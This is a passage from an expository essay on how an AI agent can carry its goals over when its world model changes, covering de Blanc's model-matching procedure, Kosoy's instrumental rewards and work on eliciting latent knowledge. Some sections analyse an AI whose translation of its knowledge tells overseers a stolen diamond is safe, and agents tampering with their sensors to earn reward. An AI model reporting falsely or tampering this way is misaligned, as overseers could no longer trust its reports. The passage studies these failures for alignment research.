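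Geiger and colleagues give the example of a child who sees two shapes and two faces and has to answer yes if both pairs match or neither does. We might explain the child's success by an algorithm that compares each pair and then compares the results. If this is right, a child who can tell an up arrow from a down arrow should also succeed when arrows replace the faces. We couldn't predict this from a lookup table built from the original trials. Geiger and colleagues suggest that linear maps may be better for predicting new cases because they rely on variables the network uses, but they expect the right restriction to depend on the kind of system, the task and the purpose of the explanation.

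The agent can therefore test a map by fitting it on part of its experience and checking whether the old model's predictions still hold on the rest, rejecting the map if they don't. The failure with unfamiliar names suggests that this test would exclude many contrived maps. But Sutter and colleagues also found that their nonlinear maps often worked on data that wasn't used to train them, and they did not establish why.

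Restricting the maps to linear ones doesn't exclude every false match either. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) imagine adding a neuron to an ordinary English language model that records whether the subject of a sentence is a man or a woman but affects nothing else. A linear map can combine this neuron with the direction in the model's activity that makes a verb singular or plural. Copying the combined coordinate from a sentence about a woman into a sentence about a man changes both, and can switch the verb from "is" to "are". The intervention test then wrongly implies that the model uses gender to choose between singular and plural verbs. The paper reports that trained linear maps find such false features in real models, both in grammatical agreement and in the addition of two-digit numbers. It concludes that passing the intervention test is necessary for a faithful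 match but not sufficient.

*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) notes that several maps may be valid even when the network and the algorithm are both fixed. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) adds that exact agreement under interventions doesn't determine which part of the network represents which variable. This matters for an agent with a goal whenever the valid maps put the goal in different places. Testing the maps on new cases can't help if they differ only by a symmetry. On the ring, all six translations predict every future move equally well, so more experience with the moves alone won't show the agent which state it used to want.

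## How well does matching the two models' predictions work?

On the ring, six maps matched the two models' predictions perfectly. More often, no map matches them perfectly, because the new model corrects the old one. De Blanc designed a procedure for this case that searches for a pair of maps that let each model imitate the other as closely as possible. It doesn't use the reward until it has found them.

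### The procedure

De Blanc works with finite-state models whose states the agent doesn't observe directly. At each step the agent issues a motor symbol, such as "left". The model then moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend on the motor symbol and the current state, and the new state produces a sensor symbol. For each motor symbol x, a matrix Tˣ holds the transition probabilities, with one column for each current state. A matrix A holds the probability of each sensor symbol in each state. The old and new models use the same motor and sensor symbols.

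The map φ from new states to old ones is stochastic, which means that it gives each new state t a probability distribution over the old states. The translated reward is the average old reward under that distribution:

R1(t) = Σ φ(s | t) · R0(s), summed over all old states s.

On the ring, the requirement that φ depend only on structure conflicts with the requirement that it match isomorphic models exactly. De Blanc adds a third requirement, which is the one that matters to an agent with a slightly wrong model: if the models are nearly isomorphic, φ should nearly be an isomorphism.

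Since an isomorphism has an inverse, de Blanc also looks for a second stochastic map, ψ, from old states to new ones. (The paper writes it φ⁻¹, though it needn't be a true inverse.) The agent can then use the old model to predict transitions in the new one. It translates its new state into old states with φ, applies the old model's transition for the action, and translates the result back with ψ. The matrix product for these steps, ψT₀ˣφ, should be close to T₁ˣ. Likewise, φT₁ˣψ should be close to T₀ˣ, and each model should predict the other's sensor readings.

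To measure closeness, de Blanc uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which expresses how badly a distribution q predicts outcomes that really follow a distribution p:

D(p ‖ q) = Σ p(i) · ln( p(i) / q(i) ).

It is zero when the two distributions are equal and positive otherwise. If p is certain of one outcome, as it always is in the corridors, the divergence is −ln q for that outcome. It is about 0.7 if q gave the outcome a probability of one half, 2.3 if q gave it one tenth, and infinite if q ruled it out. For two matrices, one adds up the divergences of their columns. The procedure then chooses φ and ψ to minimise

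Σₓ D(T₁ˣ ‖ ψT₀ˣφ) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + Σₓ D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣψ) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁ψ).

The paper prints the two sensor terms differently, as D(A₁ ‖ ψA₀φ) and D(A₀ ‖ φA₁ψ). In the corridor example, these products are undefined. A₀φ gives probabilities for three sensor readings, but ψ takes probabilities for four old squares. De Blanc's text describes the intended form, in which A₀φ is close to A₁ and A₁ψ is close to A₀.

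In the online discussion *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems by Peter de Blanc*, one reader asked why the paper uses this divergence, which changes when p and q are swapped. De Blanc fixes the direction by treating each model's own matrices as the truth and the translated ones as the approximation, but he gives no reason for preferring this measure to others. With this divergence, every pair of deterministic maps between the two corridors has an infinite total. A deterministic ψ reaches at most four of the five new squares, but some move leads to each of the five, so at least one possible outcome gets probability zero. The total can be finite only if the maps are probabilistic.

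### What a collapsed map costs

A dynamics-only bisimulation can merge all states because it only has to predict which block comes next. De Blanc's total compares predictions about individual states, so discarding information increases the total.

If φ gives every new square the same distribution over old squares, and ψ gives every old square the same distribution over new ones, the translated prediction is the same wherever the agent stands and whichever way it moves. The ten moves in the five-square corridor lead to each square equally often, so a fixed prediction adds at least 10 · ln 5, or about 16, to the total for these moves alone. The other terms bring the total for these maps to at least 36, compared with about 6.9 for the best maps that de Blanc reports.

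This protection can fail. Suppose a coin toss decides at each step whether a lamp is on, and no sensor detects the lamp. The current state then doesn't help predict the next one, and a collapsed map between two copies of this model has a total of zero, the same as an isomorphism. This does little harm, because the agent can neither see the lamp nor affect it.

The total also penalises maps for details the old model never had. In the heated room, φ can send each new state to its temperature, and ψ can guess that the blind is up with probability 0.6. This is the right translation, yet it adds about 0.69 to the total because the old model can't predict the blind. This penalty may be unavoidable, but it means the procedure trades details against one another. The total gives every state and action the same weight and doesn't include R0, so a distinction the agent cares about counts for no more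 than one it doesn't.

### The corridor test

De Blanc tested the procedure on the corridors of four and five squares, with sensors that output "left end", "right end" or "neither". The program used hill-climbing, which makes small changes and keeps those that improve the result. It started from random maps and found several local optima, and de Blanc reports the best of ten runs. The table gives φ for that run and the probability that translating a new square into the old model and back recovers the same square.

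| New square | Old 1 | Old 2 | Old 3 | Old 4 | Recovered after a round trip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.715 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.503 | 0.496 | 0 | 0.276 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.715 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The old reward is 1 on old square 4 and 0 elsewhere, so the translated reward is 1 on new square 5 and 0 elsewhere. De Blanc had judged this answer most plausible, and exact bisimulation couldn't provide it.

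De Blanc observes that the round trip comes close to recovering the original state, which is true at the ends but not in the middle. From new square 3, the agent returns to square 3 with probability 0.276 and is more likely to end up on square 2 (0.360) or square 4 (0.355). The new middle square has no counterpart in the old corridor, so φ treats it as an even mixture of its neighbours.

The test provides little evidence about whether the dynamics can locate a goal, because the sensor readings already identify this one. Only old square 4 and new square 5 produce the reading "right end", so to match the readings exactly, φ must send new square 5, and no other new square, to old square 4. That fixes the translated reward without using the transitions, which only affect how the new model's three middle squares are assigned to the old model's two. An agent with this goal could have tried to make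 its sensor read "right end" instead. De Blanc rejects goals of that kind in general, on the grounds that a sensor signal is only a proxy for what the builders want and the agent may tamper with it.

A goal in the middle of the corridor would have been a harder test. Under the printed matrix, a reward of 1 on old square 2 becomes 1 on new square 2 and 0.503 on new square 3. Whether that is right depends on why the agent wanted to be on square 2. If it wanted to be a third of the way along, the corresponding point in the new corridor lies between squares 2 and 3, so some reward for square 3 makes sense. If it wanted to be next to the left end, square 3 should be worth nothing, and the agent would be mistaken to prefer square 3 for certain over an even chance of square 2 or square 5, as it does under the translated reward. Both motives give the same reward in the old model, so no method that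 starts from R0 can distinguish them.

Or suppose the agent wants to stay as far as possible from both ends. In the old corridor, squares 2 and 3 are each worth 1. In the new corridor, the middle square is the best, but the translation makes squares 2, 3 and 4 worth about the same. No reward defined on the old corridor could make the middle square the best, because φ always gives it roughly the average of its two neighbours' values.

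### Steps and slopes

Colthurst (2013), in a commentary on de Blanc's paper, makes a more general complaint about the pullback. In the example, a robot on a line with positions 0 to 9 values each position by its number, so it wants to reach the high end. It then learns that there are 100 positions, 0 to 99, ten for each old one. The natural map divides the new position by ten and rounds down. The pullback is then a staircase, with positions 0 to 9 worth 0, 10 to 19 worth 1, and so on. The robot has no reason to go beyond position 90, although it wanted to reach the end. Colthurst thinks it would want something smooth, such as a tenth of the position's number, and suggests that it needs further preferences about what its reward function should look like.

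A reader replied that φ is stochastic, so the probabilities can shift gradually from one old state to the next, and the translated reward can rise gradually with them. The corridor example partly supports this. Suppose the agent values the four old squares at 0, 1, 2 and 3. The two best deterministic maps give the five new squares the values 0, 1, 2, 3, 3 or 0, 0, 1, 2, 3, each with a flat step at one end. De Blanc's φ gives 0, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, which has no flat step but rises unevenly. An even rise would be 0, 0.75, 1.5, 2.25, 3.

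So the reply shows that a pullback need not be a staircase, but not that the procedure will avoid one, because no term in the total favors smoothness. Also, whatever φ is, a pullback averages old rewards, so it can't exceed the largest old reward, which is 9 for the robot on the line. This rules out a tenth of the position's number, which reaches 9.9 at position 99. An eleventh of the number is still possible, since it rises just as steadily and ends at 9. But if the new model reveals states that are better than any in the old one, a pullback can give them at most the reward of the best old state.

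### Matching robots

De Blanc says that the procedure isn't practical for large models. Researchers in robotics have since scaled up a related idea. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Cross-Domain Correspondence for Control with Dynamics Cycle-Consistency*, trained networks to match two robots, or a robot and a simulation, from recordings of random movements. The recordings weren't paired, so nothing in the data indicated which moment in one corresponded to which moment in the other. Let G translate states of the first robot into states of the second, let H translate actions, and let F predict how the second robot moves. Training minimises the average of

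‖ G(x′) − F(G(x), H(x, a)) ‖,

where x′ is the state that follows x after action a. Translating the result of a movement should give the same state as translating the start and then predicting.

If G and F train together, they can trivially reduce this total error to zero by outputting zero for everything. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues therefore train F first and freeze it. They also keep G's output realistic with a discriminator, a network trained to distinguish translated states from real ones. With these measures, the method learned to match video of a real robot arm to the states of a simulated one. Given a new video of the arm, it reproduced the movement in simulation. A controller trained on one robot could also run on the other without further training. Most of these experiments used no rewards to find the match, so they provide better evidence than the corridor does that matching predictions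 can work.

The correspondence can still be wrong even when the error is zero. *Weakly Supervised Correspondence Learning* (Wang, Cao and colleagues, 2022) gives a simple example in which each robot has two recorded movements of equal length, A and B, and A should correspond to A and B to B. A translation that swaps them can have zero error, and so can one that sends both of the first robot's movements to the second robot's A. Small errors also accumulate. When Wang and colleagues matched a two-legged simulated runner with a three-legged one, the translated movement drifted further from its target with every step. Training on sequences of ten steps instead of one greatly reduced the drift.

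Longer sequences don't rule out a swap, however, so Wang and colleagues asked annotators to judge whether two states were alike in some easily visible way, such as where a four-legged robot and a five-legged one stood on the floor. The network learned to match these judgements, and its translations worked much better than earlier ones. The annotators had in effect supplied a label, and they had to decide which feature to compare.

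Another remedy is to use the rewards of the new environment. Chen, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Domain Policy Optimization via Bellman Consistency and Hybrid Critics*, point out that matching dynamics alone carries no guarantee of performance and may fail to identify the right map. They start from the old environment's Q function, where Q0(s, a) is the discounted reward that an agent can expect after taking action a in state s. They then look for a state map f and an action map g that make

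| Q0(f(t), g(a)) − R1(t, a) − γ · E[ Q0(f(t′), g(a′)) ] |

small, where t′ and a′ are the next state and action in the new environment and E is the expected value. If the expression is small, the old Q function is nearly a correct account of the new rewards, and Chen and colleagues prove a bound on how much the agent then loses. They also give a toy example in which matching by translation there and back fails but the rewards lead to a better map.

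Their robots can measure R1. An agent in an ontological crisis can't, so for that agent this remedy brings back the circularity.

### Evidence that brings its own map

Colthurst's other objection is that the agent seldom has to construct φ. Scientists replace one theory with another because of evidence, and almost any such evidence would also suggest how the two theories correspond. Special relativity, for example, limited relative velocities to the speed of light, but it also came with rules for combining velocities and calculating the effect of an acceleration. A physicist who accepted it didn't need to search for a map from the new velocities to the old ones.

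This is a fair criticism of de Blanc's setup, in which the agent has two finished models and no memory of how it got from one to the other. An explorer who discovers the fifth square by walking the corridor may well know where it is. But whether the objection holds depends on how the agent learns. A physicist who derives a new theory by correcting an older one keeps many of the old terms, while a neural network trained from scratch on the same data keeps none of them. The network's evidence may favour the new predictions without linking any internal state to an old concept.

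Such an agent could still use its experience by running both models on the same observations and noting which new states tend to occur with which old ones. Viteri, in *Abstraction, Agents, and ELK*, considers this option for a closely related problem and rejects it because the old model is sometimes wrong. If someone has tampered with a sensor and only the new model represents this, the old model will be in whatever state the false reading suggests. A map learned from such pairs can then translate "the sensor has been tampered with" as "all is well".

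### Translating an AI's knowledge

Viteri's problem is eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), which means getting an AI to reveal what it knows about the world in terms that people understand, even when what they see would deceive them. Here the old model is the human's and the new model is the AI's. The human has a utility function U on the states of the human's model. Given a map F from the AI's states to the human's, the AI could use the pullback U∘F.

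Viteri first tried the two-map form, in which one translates an AI state into human terms, lets the human model predict, and translates back. This form, the first of de Blanc's four terms, fails when the models are rich enough to hide information. In *Conversationism*, a later essay, Viteri imagines that the map stores the AI's whole state in some detail of the human's beliefs that the human model doesn't change, such as a few digits about the position of one of Jupiter's moons. The return map can then recover the AI's state from these digits and compute the AI's own prediction, so the error is zero even if the rest of the translation is wrong. The corridor is too small for this trick, because four old squares can't encode which of five new ones the agent was on. De Blanc's other terms also restrict it, since the new model has to reproduce the old one's predictions too. But a small test can't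 show that a larger system would be safe from it.

So Viteri proposed using a single map. From an AI state m, one can reach a human state in two ways:

h₁ = F( Predict_AI(m, o_AI) ) and h₂ = Predict_H( F(m), o_H ),

where o_AI and o_H are what the AI and the human observe of the same situation. In the first case the AI's model predicts and F translates the result. In the second, F translates first and the human's model predicts. Training minimises

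Dist(h₁, h₂) + λ · | U(h₁) − U(h₂) |.

Dist is the number of steps the human model needs to get from one state to the other. The second term, weighted by λ, penalizes errors more when they affect what the human values, which de Blanc's total doesn't do. *REPL's and ELK* gives the same formula and the intuition behind it, that two concepts correspond if they change in corresponding ways.

A single map can collapse by translating every AI state the same way. Viteri considered a map that sends them all to one unchanging human state, such as the heat death of the universe, and argued that observations would prevent this, since a person who sees the sun will stop believing in the heat death. The observations then serve as labels. In the version with probabilities, *Conversationism* describes another collapse, in which F translates every AI state into equal probabilities for all human states. If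 the human's predictions only move states around, as on the ring, the probabilities stay equal and the error is zero. In a comment on that essay, Jenner suggests choosing some information one cares about and requiring the map to keep it.

Viteri also acknowledges that symmetries leave several maps with the same error. If the only states are "diamond" and "no diamond", and neither ever changes, a map that swaps them does as well as the correct one. The proposal relies on realistic models having enough connections between states to rule out exact ties.

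Readers of *REPL's and ELK* pointed out that the formula takes the AI's state and the human's state as given, but nobody knows how to read either one off a neural network or a brain. A person also cannot predict what would happen next from a complete description of an AI's state, so the method needs a simulated human who can. Viteri responded by describing an experiment in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules. The "human" would see the majority colour of each 5 × 5 block, and the "AI" would see the majority colour of each 3 × 3 block. The experiment would test whether the learned map helped the human to predict better.

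### An easily predicted world

In *Good ontologies induce commutative diagrams*, Jenner gives a more fundamental reason why the proposal fails. The formula compares translations only with each other, not with the real world, so F can describe a world that is easy to predict with the human model but has nothing to do with the real one.

For example, suppose a person watches a diamond in a vault through a camera. A thief takes the diamond and fixes a photograph of it in front of the lens. The AI's model represents the theft and the photograph, and correctly predicts that the photograph will stay in place. The human model includes the possibility of such a photograph but wrongly predicts that it will fall within a minute.

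An honest F translates the AI's state as "diamond gone, photograph in front of the lens". The AI predicts that nothing will change, so h₁ is the same state again. The human model predicts that the photograph will fall, so h₂ is a different state and the honest translation has a positive error. A dishonest F translates the AI's state as "diamond in the vault". The AI still predicts no change, so h₁ is also "diamond in the vault". The human model, given a diamond on the screen, predicts the same, so both terms are zero. The utility term doesn't help, since h₁ and h₂ contain the same false diamond and are equally valuable.

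Viteri's requirement that F be reversible doesn't necessarily exclude this translation, even though a real diamond already has the description "diamond in the vault". The human model may have many states that fit that description, and Viteri allows several AI states to share a human state when the human model is simpler.

Viteri anticipates part of the problem, arguing that tampering should usually be detectable because it changes what can happen next, so states with and without tampering have different neighbours. This is plausible when the human could walk into the vault and look. Viteri is unsure about cases where no later action would reveal the tampering, and expects F to learn what the proposal calls a "white lie" when the human model would be fooled even about the next step. In *Conversationism*, Viteri concludes that none of these ways of matching models solves the problem.

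As a fix, Jenner considers choosing the F that makes the human model's predictions about the real world as accurate as possible. The AI observes the real situation, F translates the AI's state, and the human model predicts from the translated state. This rules out a fictional world whose predictions turn out false. It doesn't rule out the false translation "diamond in the vault", because that translation correctly predicts that the picture on the screen will stay the same, while the honest translation wrongly predicts that the photograph will fall. Jenner doubts that simple extensions of this approach will produce the correct translation and suspects that some important structure is missing.

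## Can values be defined so that no translation is needed?

The methods so far start from a reward defined on the old model's states and try to carry it over to the new model's states. If the reward instead refers to something that every model shares, the agent can change its model and keep its reward.

### Rewards on percepts

The simplest option is to define values over the agent's percepts, the inputs from its sensors. De Blanc notes that the set of possible percept sequences stays the same when the agent changes its model. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's theoretical ideal of an intelligent agent, relies on this by trying to maximize the numbers it receives through a reward channel. In the heated room, we could reward the agent whenever its thermometer reads "warm". A quantum model of the room still has to predict the thermometer's reading, so the agent would need no map between the models.

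De Blanc objects to such goals because a sensor signal is only a proxy for what the builders want, and the objection applies here. An agent that wants its thermometer to read "warm" can hold a match to it and leave the room cold. *Against rewards over observations* likewise argues that we can't get what we want from a smart, farsighted agent with a limited view of the world by rewarding it only for what it observes. Its author no longer endorses the post, because it treats rewards as specifying a goal, whereas rewards in training only adjust a system's behaviour. This doesn't affect de Blanc's argument, which concerns an agent whose goal is defined as the function it maximises.

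The agent could also keep a goal about the world and use its best estimate as the reward. If U(x) is the worth of state x, and d is everything the agent has observed, this gives

U′(d) = E[ U(x) | d ].

*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, a 2023 overview by the AI alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy, calls this the obvious workaround and raises several objections. One is that different agents observe different things, so their estimates have no common scale for comparing their goals. An agent in an ontological crisis has a more basic difficulty, because calculating the estimate requires probabilities for x given d. If x is a state of the old model, the agent no longer believes in such states, and if x is a state of the new model, U assigns it no value.

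Kosoy (2019), in *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards*, shows that the estimate can also hide a failure to learn. In her example, an agent starts in a state with reward 1/2. From then on, one of its two actions leads to a state with reward 1 and the other to a state with reward 0. The agent doesn't know which is which, and it can never find out because it always receives the same observation. If it considers both possibilities equally likely and the discount factor is 0.9, it can expect a total discounted reward of 5 whatever it does, while an agent that knew the right action would get 9.5.

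If we replace the reward with the estimate, every step is worth 1/2 and even the informed agent scores 5. The gap disappears from the calculation, but the agent is no better off. Kosoy traces the problem to a reward that distinguishes two states with no observable difference, and compares having such a reward to caring about a Flying Spaghetti Monster whose condition affects nothing else.

### What the environment would show

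Kosoy therefore attaches rewards to what the agent would observe under every possible course of action. Her models resemble de Blanc's, in that the agent receives observations and doesn't see the state itself. She builds up the definition of an instrumental state one step at a time:

- With no steps left, nothing can distinguish two situations, so there is only one instrumental state.
- An instrumental state for n + 1 steps gives the probability of each observation after each action. For each observation that can occur, it also gives the n-step instrumental state that follows.
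- A full instrumental state continues this description without end.

Kosoy proves that two instrumental states are the same state if, under each policy, every sequence of actions and observations has the same probability from both.

Suppose the agent in the heated room reads its thermometer after each action but can't see the blind. A one-step instrumental state consists of two numbers, the probability p of reading "warm" after heating and the probability q of reading "warm" after waiting. These states form a square. A cold room is the point (0.9, 0) and a warm room is (1, 0.5). The position of the blind doesn't affect the readings, so it isn't part of the state.

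An instrumental reward function assigns a number to each full instrumental state and has to meet two requirements. It must be continuous, so that differences which would show up only in the distant future hardly affect the reward. It must also respect probabilistic mixtures. If one instrumental state behaves like a lottery that yields state μ with probability p and state ν otherwise, its reward must be

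R(pμ + (1 − p)ν) = p·R(μ) + (1 − p)·R(ν).

A coin under a cup shows why mixtures matter. In one model, the coin has already landed, and the agent thinks heads and tails are equally likely. In another, the coin is unsettled until someone lifts the cup, and then becomes heads or tails with equal probability. No experiment can distinguish these models. In the first model, the expected reward is the average of the rewards for heads and tails. If the unsettled coin had any other reward, the agent's values would depend on which model it used. Kosoy appeals here to the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, a standard result in decision theory by which a rational agent values a lottery at the expected value of its outcomes.

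This requirement excludes some goals, such as wanting the coin to be settled without caring which way it lands. If heads and tails are both worth 1, the unsettled coin must be worth 1 too.

### Rewards as experiments

Kosoy's Theorem 1 shows that instrumental rewards are exactly the quantities an agent could measure by an experiment that ends. An experiment is a policy that stops with probability 1 in every possible environment, together with a score within fixed bounds for each record of actions and observations the policy may produce. The expected score of any experiment is an instrumental reward function. Conversely, every instrumental reward function with values between 0 and 1 equals the expected score of some experiment with scores between −2 and 2.

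In the heated room, the agent could wait one step, then score 2 if the thermometer reads "warm" and 0 otherwise. The expected score is 0.5 × 2 = 1 from a warm room and 0 from a cold room, which matches the original rewards.

To prove that a suitable experiment always exists, Kosoy first approximates the reward with a function that depends on only finitely many steps. She then adds a series of corrections that depend on more and more steps and whose sizes add up to less than 1. She finds an experiment for each term. The agent picks one of these experiments at random, with larger terms more likely, and scales up the score to compensate for the ones it didn't run. The scaling factor is less than 2, which gives the bounds on the score.

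The experiment measures the state in which it begins, and it may destroy that state. In Kosoy's illustration, an agent that wants paperclips has a closed box with levers on the outside. The levers control machinery that can shape the scrap metal inside. Mice in the box cause damage, and the sounds from it only hint at what is happening. The agent can open a shutter to look inside, but this makes the machinery move chaotically and ruin whatever it has made. So the agent should occasionally open the shutter to learn which levers work, and otherwise keep it closed. A reward for seeing paperclips would favour looking. An instrumental reward depends on what the agent would see if it looked, so it can be high even when the paperclips stay hidden.

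De Blanc's worry about stand-ins still applies to the choice of experiment. In the vault example, if the experiment is to look through the camera, a photograph in front of the lens scores as high as a real diamond. Sending someone into the vault can distinguish the two, but a good enough fake might pass that test too. The builders still need an experiment whose result depends on what they care about.

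### One reward for every model

Given any model with the same actions and observations, the agent can calculate the instrumental state I(t) of each new state t from that model's own probabilities. The reward on the new model is then

R1(t) = R(I(t)).

This resembles the pullback R1 = R0∘f, but the agent doesn't have to find the map I by comparing the new model with the old one. States of two models correspond when they make the same predictions. This condition doesn't involve R1, so the agent avoids the circularity.

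The agent also no longer needs to decide which patterns in a large network count as states. If the network gives probabilities for future observations under each course of action, those probabilities determine the instrumental state, however the network represents them internally. Newman's objection doesn't apply here because the agent doesn't choose the relations that matter.

The resulting equivalence is looser than bisimulation with observations as labels. Suppose someone is about to put a tossed coin under the cup. The first model moves from this state to hidden heads or hidden tails, and the second moves to an unsettled coin. Bisimulation distinguishes the two starting states because they lead to states that behave differently. But both starting states give the same probabilities for everything the agent could observe, so they have the same instrumental state.

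Suppose the agent in de Blanc's corridors receives a sensor reading after each move. In one experiment, it moves left, then right, and scores 1 if the second reading is "right end". It earns this reward only when starting from square 4 in the old four-square corridor, and only from square 5 in the new five-square one. De Blanc's search reached the same answer, but here the agent doesn't have to search.

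An instrumental reward can also express goals that a pullback can't, such as staying as far as possible from both ends of the corridor, which de Blanc's map couldn't carry over. Suppose the agent can also stay put and read its sensor. In a suitable experiment, it checks where it is, counts its steps to the left end, then counts the steps from there to the right end. The score is its original distance from the nearer end. This gives 1 for the two middle squares of the old corridor and 2 for the middle square of the new one. The experiment needs a step limit so that it stops even in an infinitely long corridor.

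### What learning requires

Because an experiment can measure the reward, the agent may be able to learn how to earn it. Kosoy gives the example of a robot that sorts gold and silver balls by weight. It can see every ball but doesn't know which metal is heavier until it weighs some. It therefore observes the complete state but not the reward.

She proves a bound on regret for agents of this kind, which see the full state. Regret is how much worse an agent does than one that knew the true dynamics from the start. The average regret per step goes to zero as the discount factor approaches 1. Among other conditions, the agent must not be able to make irreversible mistakes, and its experiments must have a bounded expected length. She left the case where the agent can't see the full state for later work.

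The rewards in this theorem may also depend on what the agent has observed so far. Kosoy calls these rewards semi-instrumental and considers them less informative about goals, because any behaviour is optimal for some reward of this kind. An agent that forgets its history may lose the ability to estimate them.

### What such a reward can't value

The drawback of this approach is that the agent can't care about differences that no experiment would reveal. The diamond and the piece of glass in the sealed box, for example, must have the same reward. Similarly, all the states in the six-state ring without sensors have the same instrumental state, so the goal of standing in one particular state is not an instrumental reward. The agent no longer has to choose among six equally good translations, but only because the theory excludes its goal.

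Death causes a related problem. Kosoy's definition assumes that actions and observations continue forever, so one way to include death is to add a special observation that the agent receives at every step after it dies and never before. Everything that could happen after its death then has the same instrumental state and the same reward. A robot bodyguard, for example, might be able to stop an assassin's bullets only with its own body. Whether this is worth doing depends on whether the person survives, but the reward can't reflect that.

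Kosoy discusses several remedies. One is for the agent to assume that after death it will become a "ghost" that still observes the world but can't affect it. An agent that prefers simple hypotheses might come to believe this. For example, an agent watching a room through a camera may expect the video to continue after its shutdown. Kosoy considers this too fragile to rely on. Another option is to allow unobservable rewards after death and give up the guarantee of learning. A third is to have an external adviser who knows which irreversible actions are acceptable. The reward after death could then be arbitrary, while the reward during life would still depend only on the instrumental state. Kosoy thinks one could prove a learning guarantee for this version, but she hadn't done so.

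The agent's actions and observations must also stay fixed, as de Blanc assumes too. If engineers replace its thermometer with an infrared camera, an experiment that ends with reading the thermometer no longer has a score. The agent then needs a translation between sensors instead of between models. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2025) points out that the rewards of two agents with different inputs and outputs also belong to different spaces, which makes it hard even to define when the agents have the same goal.

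### Extending the old reward

An agent that starts with an instrumental reward needs no translation while its actions and observations stay the same. But an agent in an ontological crisis starts with R0, which is defined only on the old model's states. Those states correspond to certain points in the space of instrumental states, and the agent has to extend R0 from those points to the whole space.

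The rule about mixtures determines only part of the extension. In the heated room example, the two old states determine the reward along the line through (0.9, 0) and (1, 0.5), but not elsewhere in the square. One reward that fits both states is 2q, the expected score if the agent waits and gets 2 for "warm". Another is 10p − 9, the expected score if the agent heats the room and gets 1 for "warm" and −9 for "cold". Both equal 0 in a cold room and 1 in a warm one. If the new model includes a broken heater, so that heating has the same effect as waiting, a warm room with that heater is the point (0.5, 0.5). Its reward is 1 under 2q and −4 under 10p − 9.

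In other cases, R0 may have no extension. If the old model had three separate states for the coin, two settled and one unsettled, and R0 gave the unsettled state a reward other than the average of the two settled states' rewards, no instrumental reward would agree with R0.

The corridor shows how much depends on the extension. Instead of moving left and then right, the agent could move left three times and score 1 if the reading "left end" first appears on the third move. This experiment also rewards only square 4 in the old corridor, but in the new one it rewards square 4 instead of square 5. The two experiments give the two answers that de Blanc considered, and R0 gives no reason to prefer either. No square of the new corridor has the same instrumental state as an old one, because walking from end to end takes four moves instead of three, so all the rewards in the new corridor come from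 the extension. Kosoy's approach removes the circular definition, but here the agent still faces the original question of what its goal means in a world the old model didn't describe.

De Blanc's map is one possible way to extend R0 to a new model. Kosoy doesn't know whether the result is an instrumental reward and sees no reason to expect that it is. To be one, it would have to give any new state that behaves like a mixture of others the corresponding average of their rewards, and De Blanc's procedure doesn't impose this condition.

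She suggests two other approaches. The first is geometric and chooses the extension that varies least, or projects every instrumental state onto those that the old model covers. But the natural distance measures in this space usually leave several equally good choices. The second prefers simpler extensions. By Theorem 1, any instrumental reward can be described by an experiment, so when a program can specify that experiment, the program's length measures the reward's complexity. The agent could choose the extension with the shortest program, or average over all extensions and give more weight to those with shorter programs.

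In the corridor, simplicity would probably favour the right end, because the program for moving left and then right doesn't need to store the corridor's length. But simplicity can favour the wrong goal. Suppose the old model of the vault has no photographs, so that the camera shows a diamond exactly when there is one. Looking through the camera and sending someone inside then give the same rewards in the old model, but looking through the camera is the simpler experiment, so the agent would extend its goal to one that a photograph of a diamond would satisfy. Kosoy offered the simplicity prior as a direction for research and hasn't shown that it recovers what the builders intended.

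### Hidden rewards and computations

In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, Kosoy acknowledges that there is no simple, natural way to specify instrumental rewards. She proposes "hidden rewards" as an alternative. The agent's builders choose an ontology that restricts what can happen without fixing every probability, and they assign rewards to its states. Each hypothesis about the world then includes a map from its own states to the ontology's states. This makes goals easier to write down, but it allows rewards that no experiment can detect, so the agent may again be unable to learn. Kosoy leaves open which hidden rewards are equivalent to semi-instrumental ones.

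She also argues that the ontology should be compatible with every possible pattern of observations, since nothing guarantees that a model chosen to express an agent's values will match the world. The four-square corridor fails this test because it rules out the fifth square. But even a suitable ontology still requires a translation, which is now part of each hypothesis. If two hypotheses predict the same observations but map them to different states of the ontology, the agent can only use its prior to choose between the hypotheses.

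In *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, Kosoy and Appel describe agents whose hypotheses cover both computations and physical states, and the kinds of physical state may vary from one hypothesis to another. A mathematical operation called the bridge transform determines from each hypothesis which computations the physical universe carries out. The agent's reward depends only on these computations, as *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* explains. All such agents can therefore have rewards of the same form, whatever their sensors, and an agent can care about people it never observes.

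In the original version, every hypothesis included the possibility that all computations were running. These agents plan for the worst case, so an agent had nothing to gain by preventing a computation it disliked. The 2025 work replaces the bridge transform with a version that removes this limitation, but the agent's values must still concern computations. This may suit a goal about people's experiences, if one regards those as computations, but the builders would have to restate a goal about a room's temperature in terms of which computations the universe runs.

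## Do some concepts carry over whatever the agent values?

Kosoy's rewards carry over to a new model because they depend only on the results of experiments, which every model has to predict. Some of the agent's old concepts may carry over for a similar reason. If two parts of the world are correlated, a good model has to explain why, and every good explanation may contain the same piece of information. An agent whose goal depends only on that information could find it in any new model without comparing rewards.

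In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) prove a theorem that gives the strongest guarantee so far that a concept will carry over, without mentioning value. They note that concepts often carry over in practice. Babies learn new words from a few examples, and separately trained neural networks seem to develop similar internal representations.

### Mediation and redundancy

The theorem concerns two agents, Alice and Bob, who predict the same two observables, X1 and X2. Each explains them with a latent variable, a quantity in the model other than the observables, such as the bias of a coin. In an ontological crisis, Alice's model is the old one and Bob's is the new one. A latent Λ may have two properties.

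Mediation: X1 and X2 are independent given Λ, so P(X1, X2 | Λ) = P(X1 | Λ) · P(X2 | Λ).

Redundancy: each observable alone determines Λ, so there are functions f₁ and f₂ with Λ = f₁(X1) = f₂(X2).

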